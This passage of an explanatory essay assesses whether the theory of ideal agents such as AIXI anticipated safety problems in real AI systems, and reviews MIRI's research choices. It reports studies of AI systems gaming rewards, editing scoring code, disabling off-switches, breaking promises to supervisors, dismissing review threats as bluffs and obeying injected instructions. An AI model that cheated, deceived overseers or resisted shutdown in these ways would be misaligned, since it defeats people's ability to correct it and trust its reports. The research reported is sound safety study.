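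In practice they ran programs in a language with only seven instructions, and stopped each program after 1,000 steps or 256 output symbols. They trained five kinds of network in three sizes. These included Transformers, the design behind today's language models, and LSTMs, an older design that reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory.

Larger networks predicted better. The networks never saw the programs that generated the data, but all of them beat a loose benchmark calculated from those programs. Transformers trained on the programs' outputs also became slightly more accurate at 15 separate algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. In another experiment, with data from random context trees, the largest Transformer and LSTM matched the best possible predictor.

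The Transformers were trained on 256-symbol sequences and did poorly on 1,024-symbol sequences from the context trees and the algorithmic tasks. This is a serious gap because Solomonoff's guarantee covers infinite sequences. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks imitate the universality of Solomonoff induction.

### How small errors become large ones

Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) reviewed this work in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* and named imperfect training as an important open problem for the theory. Li and Teng (2026) studied this problem in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*. They measured a network's imperfection by its excess loss $\eta$, the number of bits by which its average loss on a whole training sequence exceeds the ideal predictor's.

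If $\eta$ is 0.01 bits, the network's extra squared error, averaged over all environments according to the prior, is at most $\eta\ln 2$, or about 0.007. But the network could still do badly on a sequence whose opening has a one-in-a-million chance under the prior. If it guessed the next 10,000 symbols at random after that opening, its average loss would rise by at most 10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.01 bits, because training almost never reaches the opening. In an environment that always produces this sequence, those guesses would add up to a squared error of 5,000. If that environment's weight is also about one in a million, the ideal predictor's total squared error there is at most about 14.

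Li and Teng proved that infinitely many computable environments allow failures of this kind. Their bounds also depend, again, on the choice of machine. If switching machines changes program lengths by up to $c$ bits, the bound on average error includes a term proportional to $4^c\eta$, and $4^c$ is about a million when $c$ is 10.

An agent that acts on its predictions has a further problem, because its planner determines which predictions matter and tends to favour actions whose results the model overestimates. Suppose the agent pulls a lever in only 1 training episode in 1,000, but in every episode once training is finished. Suwandi shows that an excess loss of 0.01 bits can then grow to as much as 10 bits. If the task is also rare, the two effects can multiply, though only when the agent's earlier observations have revealed which task it faces. If training never includes the lever, low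 loss gives no information about what will happen when the agent pulls it.

A more reassuring result applies to estimates of total reward on a scale from 0 to 1. The error is at most the chance of reaching a situation that training covered poorly, plus a term that shrinks with the excess loss $\eta$. If $\eta$ is 0.001 and a poorly covered situation is one that is more than ten times as common in use as in training, that term is about 0.06.

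Approximation also affects safety guarantees. In 2026, Ebtekar and Cohen proposed Golden Handcuffs, a pessimistic agent that sometimes hands control to a mentor. Suwandi found a cautious rule that makes an approximate agent defer whenever the ideal one would, but also gave a counterexample in which the two agents defer at the same times and the approximate one still fails to avoid bad events that the ideal one avoids. Theorems like these could apply to a neural network of any design, but only if its excess loss is small in the required sense, which a good score on ordinary test data doesn't establish.

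### Whether language models predict like Solomonoff

In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) tested 26 versions of openly available language models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters. They built a set of 177,591 simple programs that print sequences of three digits. The set is small enough that they could calculate a Solomonoff-style mixture's prediction exactly. In this mixture, the simplest program has about 117,000 times the weight of the most complex.

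They compared the models with the Krichevsky–Trofimov code, a standard predictor that does not take program length into account. A mixture that gives this code a weight of 0.1 can never fall more than $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits, behind it on any sequence. After 24 digits, every model had fallen further behind than that on its worst sequence. The best model trailed by 4.5 bits, the median by 36.5 and the worst by 128.

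The 3.32-bit limit follows from the weight of 0.1, which the researchers chose. A Solomonoff predictor must also have some limit, but it could be larger on another machine, so exceeding 3.32 bits is not decisive evidence against the comparison with Solomonoff. Over 256 digits, the three models nearest the line levelled off at about 7 to 13 bits, as a mixture with a smaller weight on the code would. Three others kept falling further behind, which is better evidence against the comparison, though they might still level off after more digits.

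Zenil and colleagues could not establish that larger models come closer to the mixture. One model family seemed to get closer as its models grew and another seemed to move away, but putting spaces between the digits changed the pattern. The researchers limit their conclusions to this set of programs and this way of presenting the digits. They also favour a rival approach that searches explicitly for programs.

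### Whether training leads to AIXI

AIXI Labs believes that increasingly powerful agents that keep learning over long periods converge on some version of AIXI, but it is unsure how closely or by what route. Its open questions include how limits on computation and model size affect the preference for simplicity, and whether some other predictor is better than Solomonoff's. In one reply in the discussion of its announcement, the organisation calls language models the best known approximation to AIXI.

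It is fairly clear that someone could define a sequence of agents that converges. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that their limited versions of the Solomonoff prior converge to the full one as the limits on program length, running time and output increase. Leike and Hutter's work on computability shows that a procedure can settle on nearly optimal actions, though there is no known limit on how long this takes. Neither result shows what ordinary training produces.

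"Some version of AIXI" is also too loose to test. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter proved that for an agent with a finite lifetime, every policy is optimal under some universal prior, so even a thermostat counts as a version of AIXI. The belief can be tested only if someone specifies the prior, or at least rules out the dogmatic ones, before observing the agents' behavior.

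The experiments so far don't settle whether current training converges toward ideal agents. Grau-Moya and colleagues tested only prediction, as did Zenil and colleagues. Current training also uses short, separate tasks, while the belief in convergence is about long-term learning. Wyeth provisionally takes a more modest position that doesn't depend on convergence, which is that AIXI is the simplest model rich enough to capture the problems of aligning a superintelligence.

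To test the belief directly, researchers could fix a prior over a set of environments small enough that they can calculate AIXI's choices exactly. They could then train a series of increasingly capable agents that keep learning over long tasks, and measure how much expected reward each loses by departing from those choices. If the belief is right, the loss should shrink along the series, even in rare environments and after actions that were rare in training. Agreement with AIXI on easy choices would show only that the agents were becoming more capable, so the most informative choices would be those on which competent agents with different priors disagree, such as how much reward to give up now to find out which environment they are in.

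## Did the problems studied in ideal agents appear in real systems?

Even if training never produces anything like AIXI, the theory could have been useful by drawing attention to problems that later appeared in real systems. DeepMind's 2017 grid-based safety environments were an early test of this, which put ordinary learning agents into small versions of the problems studied in the theory.

### Safety problems on a grid

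*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced nine worlds, each a grid of at most 10 by 10 cells on which the agent moves one cell at a time. In a typical world, the agent gains 50 points for reaching the goal, loses 1 point for each step, and has at most 100 steps.

Each world has a reward, which the agent sees and learns from, and a hidden performance score, which measures what the designers want. A world poses a specification problem if the two differ and a robustness problem if they are the same. In a robustness problem, the agent has to cope with something like a change of layout after training. Leike and colleagues suggested giving specification problems higher priority, because an agent that falls into lava loses reward and so has a reason to improve, while an agent that exploits a faulty reward does not.

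"AI Safety Gridworlds" tested two learning algorithms of the time. A2C adjusts its policy directly, while Rainbow is an elaborate form of Q-learning. The table covers the six worlds in which the agent can exploit a loophole, cause damage or change itself.

| World | What the agent can do | Where the problem came from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato watering | Put a bucket on its head, which makes every plant look watered | Ring and Orseau's delusion box | Both agents used the bucket |
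| Off-switch | Press a button that disables the mechanism for stopping it | Orseau and Armstrong's work on interruption | A2C pressed the button, Rainbow did not |
| Whisky and gold | Drink whisky for 5 points, after which most of its moves are random | Theory of self-modifying agents | Rainbow drank the whisky (A2C not tested) |
| Boat race | Go back and forth over one arrow instead of doing laps | A fault in the video game *CoastRunners* | Both went back and forth |
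| Absent supervisor | Take a shortcut that costs 30 points only when a supervisor is present | Work with Max Harms and others at MIRI | Both took the shortcut when unsupervised |
| Side effects | Push a box into a corner on the way to the goal | Machine learning research on side effects | Both ignored the box |

In the off-switch world, the route with the higher average reward has the lower performance score. The direct route crosses a cell that stops the agent half the time and holds it there until the episode ends. Suppose this route takes 8 steps and a detour past the button takes 12. The direct route earns 50 − 8 = 42 if the agent isn't stopped and −100 if it is, an average of −29. The detour always earns 38, so an agent that maximises reward presses the button. The performance score counts only episodes without an interruption, so the direct route scores higher, 42 to 38.

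Rainbow behaved as Orseau and Armstrong's theorem predicts, although the researchers first had to make it learn from the action the interruption forced on it rather than the one it had proposed. Rainbow valued each state as though it would always take its best action. This made it safe under interruption but hurt it in the whisky world, where it didn't account for how erratically it would move after drinking. When the researchers gave it Sarsa's update rule instead, it learned to avoid the whisky.

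Leike and colleagues expected the failures on specification problems, because neither algorithm could detect that its reward was wrong. They had also built the loopholes into the tests themselves. The experiments showed that ordinary learning algorithms will exploit such loopholes, but did not measure how often loopholes occur in practice.

### The same worlds with language models

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the grids into text and gave them to four language models. The prompt included the grid and the available moves but not the goal or the penalties. In the absent supervisor world, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 points of visible reward and 13.4 points of performance. Çağatan and Zhao count this as gaming the reward, but the evidence is weak because the model wasn't told about the penalty and took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was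 present.

Good scores could also be misleading. Qwen3-235B-Thinking did very well on the off-switch world's hidden score because it never tried to avoid being stopped, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption cell for an object to collect.

Their training experiments are more informative. Çağatan and Zhao used reinforcement learning to train four smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Before training, these models had shown no comparable gap between visible reward and performance. In the boat race, the two largest ended up going back and forth over one arrow, which earned them about 22 points of visible reward but left their performance near 0. A longer memory of past moves, more precise credit for each step, and prompts that encouraged exploration made no difference in the worlds where the researchers tried them.

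The visible reward barely favored completing laps over cheating. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps without any additional training and earned about 24 points of visible reward, hardly more than the models that cheated, although it scored 48 on the separate performance measure.

Çağatan and Zhao trace the failure to a lack of exploration. The models were competent enough to find the nearest reward immediately, and training reinforced that behaviour before they had tried anything else. Ring and Orseau's agent, by contrast, uses the delusion box because it has explored enough to understand it. The theory anticipated the failure, but its cause in these small models was different.

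### How often language models cheat

In 2024, Anthropic published an early demonstration of reward tampering in a language model. Carson Denison and colleagues trained a model on a series of increasingly serious exploits, beginning with flattering the user. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its own reward. The model edited that code in well under 1% of trials, though it had never been trained to do so.

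A year later, researchers were finding reward hacking that they had not set out to teach. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models from several developers that exploited bugs in scoring code instead of solving the problem. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, noted that the models disavowed such strategies when asked, so they apparently knew that users didn't want this behavior.

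The US standards agency NIST connects the trend to developers' growing use of reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming. A program can check code automatically, so developers can train models on huge numbers of tasks without anyone judging the results, but a model can also learn to pass the check without doing the task. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) examines leading coding models on tasks that they solve only some of the time. On hard problems, the models tended to find the answer somewhere instead of working it out. The paper attributes this to training environments that leaked answers.

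Experiments on this kind of training still use two scores, as the gridworlds did. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), four models train on 1,461 programming tasks, with rewards based on a test program that they can fool. A stricter program that doesn't affect the reward checks their work afterwards. *EvilGenie* (2025) compares three ways of detecting cheating: extra tests that the model never sees, a second language model as a judge, and a check for edited test files. The judge worked very well in clear cases, and the extra tests added little.

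A model that learns to cheat on some tasks can start cheating on others. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, training GPT-4.1 on minor cheating raised its rate of successful cheating on tasks with serious harms from 28% to 78%. All the tasks were artificial and had a similar structure, so the increase may be smaller in other settings. Giving a model a good character first may not prevent it from learning to cheat. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) finds that models trained to follow a set of values still learned to cheat when later training rewarded it.

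Cheating rates vary widely between models and tests. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which gives models tools and realistic shortcuts, found rates from 0% to 13.9% across 13 models. The security company Gray Swan found a much wider range with its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a comparison of leading models. According to Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

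Some of the most capable models cheated least, so greater ability evidently doesn't have to bring a high rate of cheating. Still, TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan, which argues that developers should aim for a rate very close to zero because agents have many chances to cheat every day. At a rate of 0.8%, an agent with 100 chances a day would cheat almost once a day on average.

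The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to check each run of its cybersecurity tests for cheating. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five models tested cheated at least once and, when asked about it afterwards, described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

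However, reinforcement learning does not automatically produce reward hacking. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, reports that its researchers could not produce high rates of hacking in any training run they had the resources to study. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts at a solution that contained bugs the weak tests missed.

### Cheating on a task and seeking reward

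These rates don't establish why a model cheats, because the same behaviour can have different causes. A coding model that deletes a test its program fails may be trying to get reward, as AIXI would. Or it may have picked up a habit of making tests pass, without any thought of reward. Turner expected training to produce systems of this second kind.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate these explanations. They measured whether a model behaves differently when it comes to believe that the grader, the automated process that scores its work, rewards something different. To change that belief, they trained the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described what the grader rewards but never how AI models respond.

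Changing one belief was not enough. A model that learns that the grader likes a certain coding style may infer that users like it too and adopt it for their sake. The researchers therefore made two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader wants style A and users want style B, and the other learned the reverse. If $R$ is the rate at which a copy uses style A, the measure is

$$R(\text{grader wants A, users want B}) - R(\text{grader wants B, users want A})$$

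A large positive number means the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and the method mostly identified the right party. The exception was a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in its reinforcement learning and before any safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it needed that tool to finish the task. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who want honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished.

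| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 coding tests, the model also increasingly preferred the grader's style over that of users or company leaders during training. The increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. The model's choices between other parties changed much less, so it had not simply become more responsive to documents in general.

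The method also links cheating to reward-seeking. Training gpt-oss-120b, an open model, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points. In another model, Kimi K2.5, the same kind of training raised the shift from 2 points to 15. How much training a model to cheat leads to general reward-seeking seems to depend on the model.

These results are the best evidence against Turner's expectation that reward-seeking would remain marginal in practice, but they do not show that o3 maximised reward above everything else, as AIXI does. Højmark and colleagues use a much weaker condition, calling a model reward-seeking if its beliefs about the grader guide what it does. A model could also please the grader to protect some other goal from further training, and their method cannot distinguish this from seeking reward for its own sake.

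*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a simpler test, in which the model receives a direct instruction and a hint that the scoring favours a different answer. The late version of o3 followed the hint more often than the early version or the one OpenAI released. It sometimes did so even when told that people would review its reasoning, and in these cases it often reasoned that the threat of review was a bluff. But here too, the post concludes that researchers cannot yet tell whether the model wanted reward for its own sake.

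Thinking about reward is also different from cheating. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) describes how models reason about the way they are tested. According to OpenAI, this reasoning became more common during o3's training. But a critical reply, *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, quotes the researchers' statement that successful reward hacking remained very rare over the same period.

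The best-known incident of 2026 occurred in July, when about 700 OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. This interest in the scorer looks like reward-seeking, but the incident is hard to interpret. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, which an agent that cared only about its own reward would normally avoid. Others believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they may have thought they had little to lose.

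### What became of the theory's problems

The table sets the main problems posed for ideal agents beside what researchers later found.

| Problem | Later observed? | In what form | Did the theory supply a usable remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward tampering | Yes | Models edited tests or scoring code | Partly: checking the reward against several sources helps, but models still find gaps |
| Self-modification | Only in a toy world | Rainbow drank the whisky | No: Sarsa, an existing learning rule, was enough in the toy world |
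| Interruption | Yes | A2C disabled its off-switch, and some language models got around shutdown in tests | Yes for Q-learning, but not for language models |
| Learning values | Yes | Models exploited errors in learned measures of what people prefer | Partly: it explained the problem, but the working methods came from elsewhere |
| Modelling equals | Yes, loosely | Agents that were supposed to be isolated coordinated with one another | No: the theorems describe ideal players and don't help anyone supervise real ones |

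The theory came closer to a practical remedy for interruption than for the other problems. It predicted which learning rules would be safe to interrupt, and Rainbow and A2C behaved as predicted. But developers mostly train language models with methods that adjust the policy directly, as A2C does, and these methods must be modified to be safely interruptible. A language model might also resist shutdown because of something it learned from text, which Orseau and Armstrong's analysis does not cover. The evidence on shutdown is also fragile, since *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* found that results on such tests depend heavily on the prompt's wording.

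The most successful method for learning values came from deep learning. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained agents from people's judgments about which of two short clips showed better behaviour. Leike, Martic and Legg co-wrote both that paper and the gridworlds paper, but the method uses a neural network to predict the judgments and needs neither AIXI nor the Solomonoff prior. Developers later used it to make language models helpful, and found that models trained too hard on predicted approval learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes. The method still has difficulty recognising human values, a problem Dewey's formula had also left open.

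### What the theory did not bring forward

Several of the main safety problems with language models have no counterpart in AIXI. One is interpretability, or working out what a trained network is computing. AIXI's beliefs are weights on programs and its goal is part of its definition, so there is nothing comparable to decode. Examining a trained network's internals can reveal things that its behaviour does not. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including cases where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

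Supervising models that reason in language is another. Reading a model's reasoning before it acts is now a common way to catch cheating, but AIXI has no written reasoning to read. Written reasoning also does not always give warning. In Højmark and colleagues' tests, the two versions of o3 took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42% of runs but wrote about it in only 30–32%.

Language models also have trouble separating instructions from information. Someone can hide a command in a web page or document, and a model that reads it may obey. Fakti reports that in Gray Swan's tests, attacks using malicious instructions succeeded 2.3% of the time against one version of Gemini 4 and 94.3% against an Nvidia model. The problem does not arise in the theory of AIXI, because AIXI treats everything it perceives as evidence about its environment and has no special tendency to obey any of it.

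The theory also largely left out plain incompetence. In one gridworld, the researchers moved a bridge over lava by one cell after training. Both agents performed very badly, sometimes walking straight into the lava, because they had learned a route but had not learned to avoid the lava beside it.

Leike and colleagues knew their collection was incomplete. They left out interpretability, supervising systems too capable for people to check easily, and learning rewards from people, because they found these hard to express as gridworlds. The omissions therefore reflect the format as well as the theory behind it.

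### Whether researchers would have found reward hacking anyway

Researchers would almost certainly have found reward hacking without the theory of ideal agents, because people who did not use the theory had already found it. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an agent that had learned to collect points in *CoastRunners* by circling endlessly instead of finishing the race. The boat race in "AI Safety Gridworlds" is based on this case. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which Amodei and colleagues published the same year, also included reward hacking and used examples from ordinary machine learning.

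The general worry is older still. *'AI safety' tag*, a bibliography on Gwern's website, includes a 1960 essay by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, on learning machines whose strategies baffle their programmers. It also lists a 2018 collection of anecdotes about simulated evolution, in which programs often met their stated goal in ways nobody had intended. When developers began training language models on automatically checked code, they encountered the problem in their own systems and would have had to deal with it regardless of what they had read.

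Reward tampering is a stronger case for the theory. Ring and Orseau described why an agent might take control of its own inputs in 2011, 13 years before Anthropic's experiment, and the tomato world let researchers test their argument. This gave people a reason to look for tampering before any system could do much of it. But a coding model can edit its tests as soon as it has access to the files, and a developer who noticed would recognise this as cheating without knowing about the delusion box. The theory's clearest separate contribution is in the work on interruption, where researchers used it to explain in advance why two ordinary learning algorithms would respond differently to the same off-switch.

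## Was this the right way to choose research problems?

Researchers can study real problems and still choose badly if they would have learned more by working on something else. MIRI is the best test case for whether starting from an unlimited agent was a good way to choose problems. From 2013 it put most of its research effort into idealised reasoning, outside experts reviewed some of the results in 2016, and MIRI has since explained why it changed direction.

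### The argument from unlimited computing power

In 2015 MIRI said it found problems by asking what researchers would still be unable to solve if the task were far simpler, for example if they had a computer the size of Jupiter and wanted it to do only one simple thing. It kept the problems that mathematicians could already work on, that ordinary AI research would probably not solve, and that people could not safely hand over to an AI.

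Some problems are easy in principle with a huge computer. Suppose an indestructible box displays a picture and questions about it, then scores the answers. With enough computing power, a program that is roughly a bounded version of AIXI would become very good at answering the questions. Making the program efficient would take far more work, which MIRI left to others.

But if the program can open the box, it will probably do so and fix the score at the maximum. A bigger computer doesn't help, and nobody knew what program to write instead. MIRI chose to work on problems like this because it thought that anyone who couldn't write the program for a Jupiter-sized computer wasn't ready to design a practical program.

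Computer chess was the main precedent. *Unbounded analysis*, an article on the Alignment Forum, points out that 47 years passed between Shannon's ideal player and Deep Blue's victory over the world champion, and that programmers needed several new ideas to get there. An ideal solution may therefore be a long way from a practical one. But someone who has no ideal solution, like Poe in 1836, doesn't yet understand what work the program has to do.

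*Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) reproduces an email in which Yudkowsky described the same progression. People start by joking that it might be dangerous to be the person holding an AI's off switch. Then they realise that nobody knows how to make an agent indifferent to the switch. Next they solve this problem for an agent with unlimited computing power, and much later for real machine learning systems. Yudkowsky expected much of the benefit to come early, from getting people to notice the danger. He thought the techniques used in practice would have very simple cores, and that a difficult proof usually meant MIRI was still confused.

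*Unbounded analysis* also describes how the method can go wrong. Nobody can run the program, so mistakes are harder to catch. Researchers may also assume away the hard part of the problem. For example, an agent that checks its successor by simulating it exactly has to be larger than the successor, so studying it can't show how an agent might trust something more capable than itself. Or researchers may add a term to the equation for "all effects on the agent's own hardware" and never say how to calculate it. A paper being easy to write is a warning sign of either mistake.

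### What chess had that alignment lacked

Shannon could define exactly what counts as winning at chess. Soares and Fallenstein say that a chess programmer needs a definition of checkmate as well as the idea of searching a tree. Alignment researchers had no comparable definition of what people want, and a more powerful search for the wrong thing leads to worse results. MIRI tried to avoid this problem by studying simple goals, such as making diamond, but it couldn't fully specify those either.

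The rules of chess also determine what each move does, and the player is not on the board. AIXI has to learn the rules of its environment, but it is still defined as separate from that environment, which is why MIRI thought Hutter had solved only part of the problem.

The most important difference is probably how the ideal relates to practice. A chess program that looks four moves ahead does the same thing as Shannon's player on a smaller scale, and its programmers can measure progress by counting wins. Alpha-beta pruning, one of the ideas that came between Shannon and Deep Blue, shortens the search by skipping lines of play that can't affect the choice of move. With 30 moves available in every position, a full search four moves deep examines 810,000 final positions. With the best possible ordering of moves, a pruned search examines 1,799 and finds an equally good move.

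The theory of ideal agents has few results like this. A network that predicts almost perfectly on average can still fail badly in rare situations, and an agent that behaves well under supervision may stop doing so when nobody can intervene. A chess programmer usually discovers a flaw when the program loses a game, and can then try again.

The ideal player also lacks part of what makes people good at chess. A sensible player suspects a trap when a strong opponent makes what looks like a terrible move, but Shannon's player doesn't need to, because it has already examined every reply. People who supervise an AI more capable than themselves will be in the sensible player's position, and a theory of players who see everything gives them little guidance.

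A commenter on *MIRI's Approach* thought MIRI had drawn the wrong conclusion from its own method. They argued that if a problem seems impossible even with vast computing power, the assumptions behind it may be wrong. They suggested testing safety long before AI became superintelligent, perhaps in a population of 100 childlike AIs, and building on the safest designs.

MIRI responded to proposals like this by arguing that tests can leave out what matters. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. One solution used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. A simulation that didn't include the radio effect would not have revealed this. That is a good reason to distrust testing alone, but a theory can also leave out factors like the nearby computer.

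Assuming unlimited resources is not unusual. A standard theorem in machine learning shows that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range, with no limit on the network's size. The success of deep learning doesn't refute MIRI's argument either. Soares and Fallenstein accepted that applications often come before theory, and argued only that some theory should come first when mistakes could kill people. The chess analogy supports their view that it is valuable to state a problem exactly, but it gives much less reason to expect that a solution for an unlimited agent will lead to a practical one.

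### Open Philanthropy's review

People outside MIRI had doubted its choice of problems for some time. In a 2013 conversation transcribed in MIRI (2014), Jacob Steinhardt questioned whether developers had to design an AI for safety from the start, and thought they could add safety later if researchers did more technical work on it. Dario Amodei asked why a system's overall goals should matter when someone was building a low-level part such as a vision module. Yudkowsky was comfortable with ordinary learned vision, but not with learned policies that controlled how an AI modified itself.

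Three years later both men advised Open Philanthropy, which was considering a large grant to MIRI. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best recent results, preferably by newer staff. Four were about logical uncertainty, and the fifth was about programs that reason about programs like themselves.

The four technical advisers were Steinhardt, Amodei, Christiano and Chris Olah, and two of them reviewed each of the four papers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also reviewed papers. Daniel Dewey, who had proposed the value-learning agent in 2011 and by then worked for Open Philanthropy, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

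They concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress and, tentatively, that its agenda had little potential to reduce the risks of AI compared with other research they might fund. The advisers thought the work as a whole was about what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. One paper, on a system for checking proofs, impressed its outside reviewer.

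Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years and instead gave it $500,000 for one year. It was unsure of its assessment, partly because Christiano, who had thought about these problems longest, was the most optimistic about MIRI's work. It also wanted to support different approaches and to recognise MIRI's early role in drawing attention to the alignment problem. It later recommended a renewal of $3.75 million over three years.

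The review is better evidence about MIRI's agenda than about AIXI. None of the five results was about an agent that seizes its reward. The sample was of recent work by newer staff and did not include the reflective oracles that MIRI developed with Hutter's students. Still, all five results came from the method of solving a problem in principle first, and experts who took the risks seriously were not persuaded.

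### MIRI's reply and Dewey's doubts

MIRI (2016) called the reviews generally negative and the criticisms reasonable. Its main defence was that two of the weaker papers had led directly to logical induction, then unpublished. One paper had shown how to respect logical relationships between mathematical claims, and the other how to learn from patterns in those claims. The simple methods for doing each were incompatible, and logical induction came from trying to combine them. MIRI's defence makes a fair point about how theory develops, but it doesn't address the advisers' doubts that logical induction would matter for deep learning.

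One adviser gave double Q-learning as an example of more promising research. Ordinary Q-learning tends to be too optimistic because it uses the highest of several imprecise estimates. If ten actions are all worth 0 and each estimate is a little too high or too low, the highest estimate will usually be above 0. Double Q-learning fixes this by choosing an action with one set of estimates and valuing it with another. The adviser wanted to know whether a particular system behaved reasonably, and thought MIRI's results about behaviour in the limit were the wrong target.

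Soares agreed that this was good research but thought machine learning researchers would do it anyway. He accepted that real systems would rely on heuristics, but warned that heuristics approximating something that wouldn't work probably wouldn't work either. He thought he and the advisers disagreed mainly about how hard it would be to align an advanced AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and about whether basic research could change which kind of AI people built first.

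Dewey explained his doubts more fully in 2017. He agreed with most of MIRI's criticisms of AIXI, and with its view that nobody should build an advanced AI without good reason to think it was aligned. But he doubted "highly reliable agent design", MIRI's name for the search for a complete and principled description of good reasoning. He knew of no case in which such a description had helped anyone fix or avoid a problem in a real AI system. AIXI and Solomonoff's predictor were the closest examples, and neither seemed to have been applicable. However, two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him AIXI was a useful source of inspiration.

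Dewey thought the research had only about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned systems, even if it matured and little other alignment research took place. He lowered this estimate to about 10% because he expected more from training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He still wanted to fund some of the research, since few others would, and thought MIRI was about the right size.

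Soares replied that AIXI's influence was limited because it combined ideas that AI researchers already used, such as tree search and a preference for simple hypotheses. He thought probability theory was a better precedent, since it helps people design systems that are nothing like a perfect Bayesian reasoner. Another reader suggested that Christiano's approach, on which Dewey's hopes largely rested, might look better only because fewer people had looked for faults in it.

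Later events support Dewey's view on the practical question, since developers now train language models on human judgments. Work on safe interruption is a partial exception to his claim that theories of ideal reasoning hadn't helped, but its useful results didn't depend on a complete theory of rational agents.

### Why MIRI changed direction

In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), Soares announced that most of MIRI's new research would stay private unless someone specifically decided to release it. MIRI was still studying embedded agents, but in 2017 it had also begun looking for a new foundation for AI that would be easier to understand and align than neural networks trained by gradient descent. This work involved writing software, so both engineers and mathematicians could contribute.

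MIRI's reasons for secrecy included wanting to spend less time explaining half-formed ideas and worrying that its research might advance AI capabilities. Soares illustrated this worry by comparing interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic gives a lower and an upper limit for each calculation, so the square root of 2 might come out as "between 1.41 and 1.42". This makes errors easier to control but doesn't make computers faster. Probability theory helped people invent modern machine learning. MIRI couldn't tell in advance which kind of discovery its research would produce.

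Secrecy made the project much harder for outsiders to assess, but MIRI itself reported that it had not worked. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. He did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. The project sought foundations that people could actually build on, so its failure is only weak evidence against studying unlimited agents. The same update described infra-Bayesianism, on which Kosoy later based infra-Bayesian physicalism, as some of MIRI's most interesting public work that year.

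In 2024 MIRI changed direction again. It explained in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that it had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful about an international agreement to halt frontier AI. It continued to support some technical research, but said its main aim was now to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development.

| Year | Decision or judgement | Main reason given | Did the reason concern idealised agents? |
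|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy makes a smaller grant | Limited progress and doubtful relevance to deep learning | Partly |
| 2017 | Dewey is ambivalent about expanding MIRI's theoretical work | Complete theories of reasoning had not helped with real systems | Yes |
| 2018 | MIRI keeps most new research private | Speed, focus and fear of advancing capabilities | No |
| 2020 | MIRI moves away from its 2017 project | Slow progress, for uncertain reasons | Not directly |
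| 2024 | MIRI puts communication and policy first | Too little time to solve alignment | No |

The clearest objections to the idealisation came from outside MIRI. In its announcements, MIRI wrote more about the time available than about method. The time available still affects the choice of method, because an approach that needs decades of theory is a poor choice if advanced AI arrives sooner. By its own account, MIRI was already alarmed in 2018 by the speed of progress in machine learning.

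### What Leike and Everitt did at DeepMind

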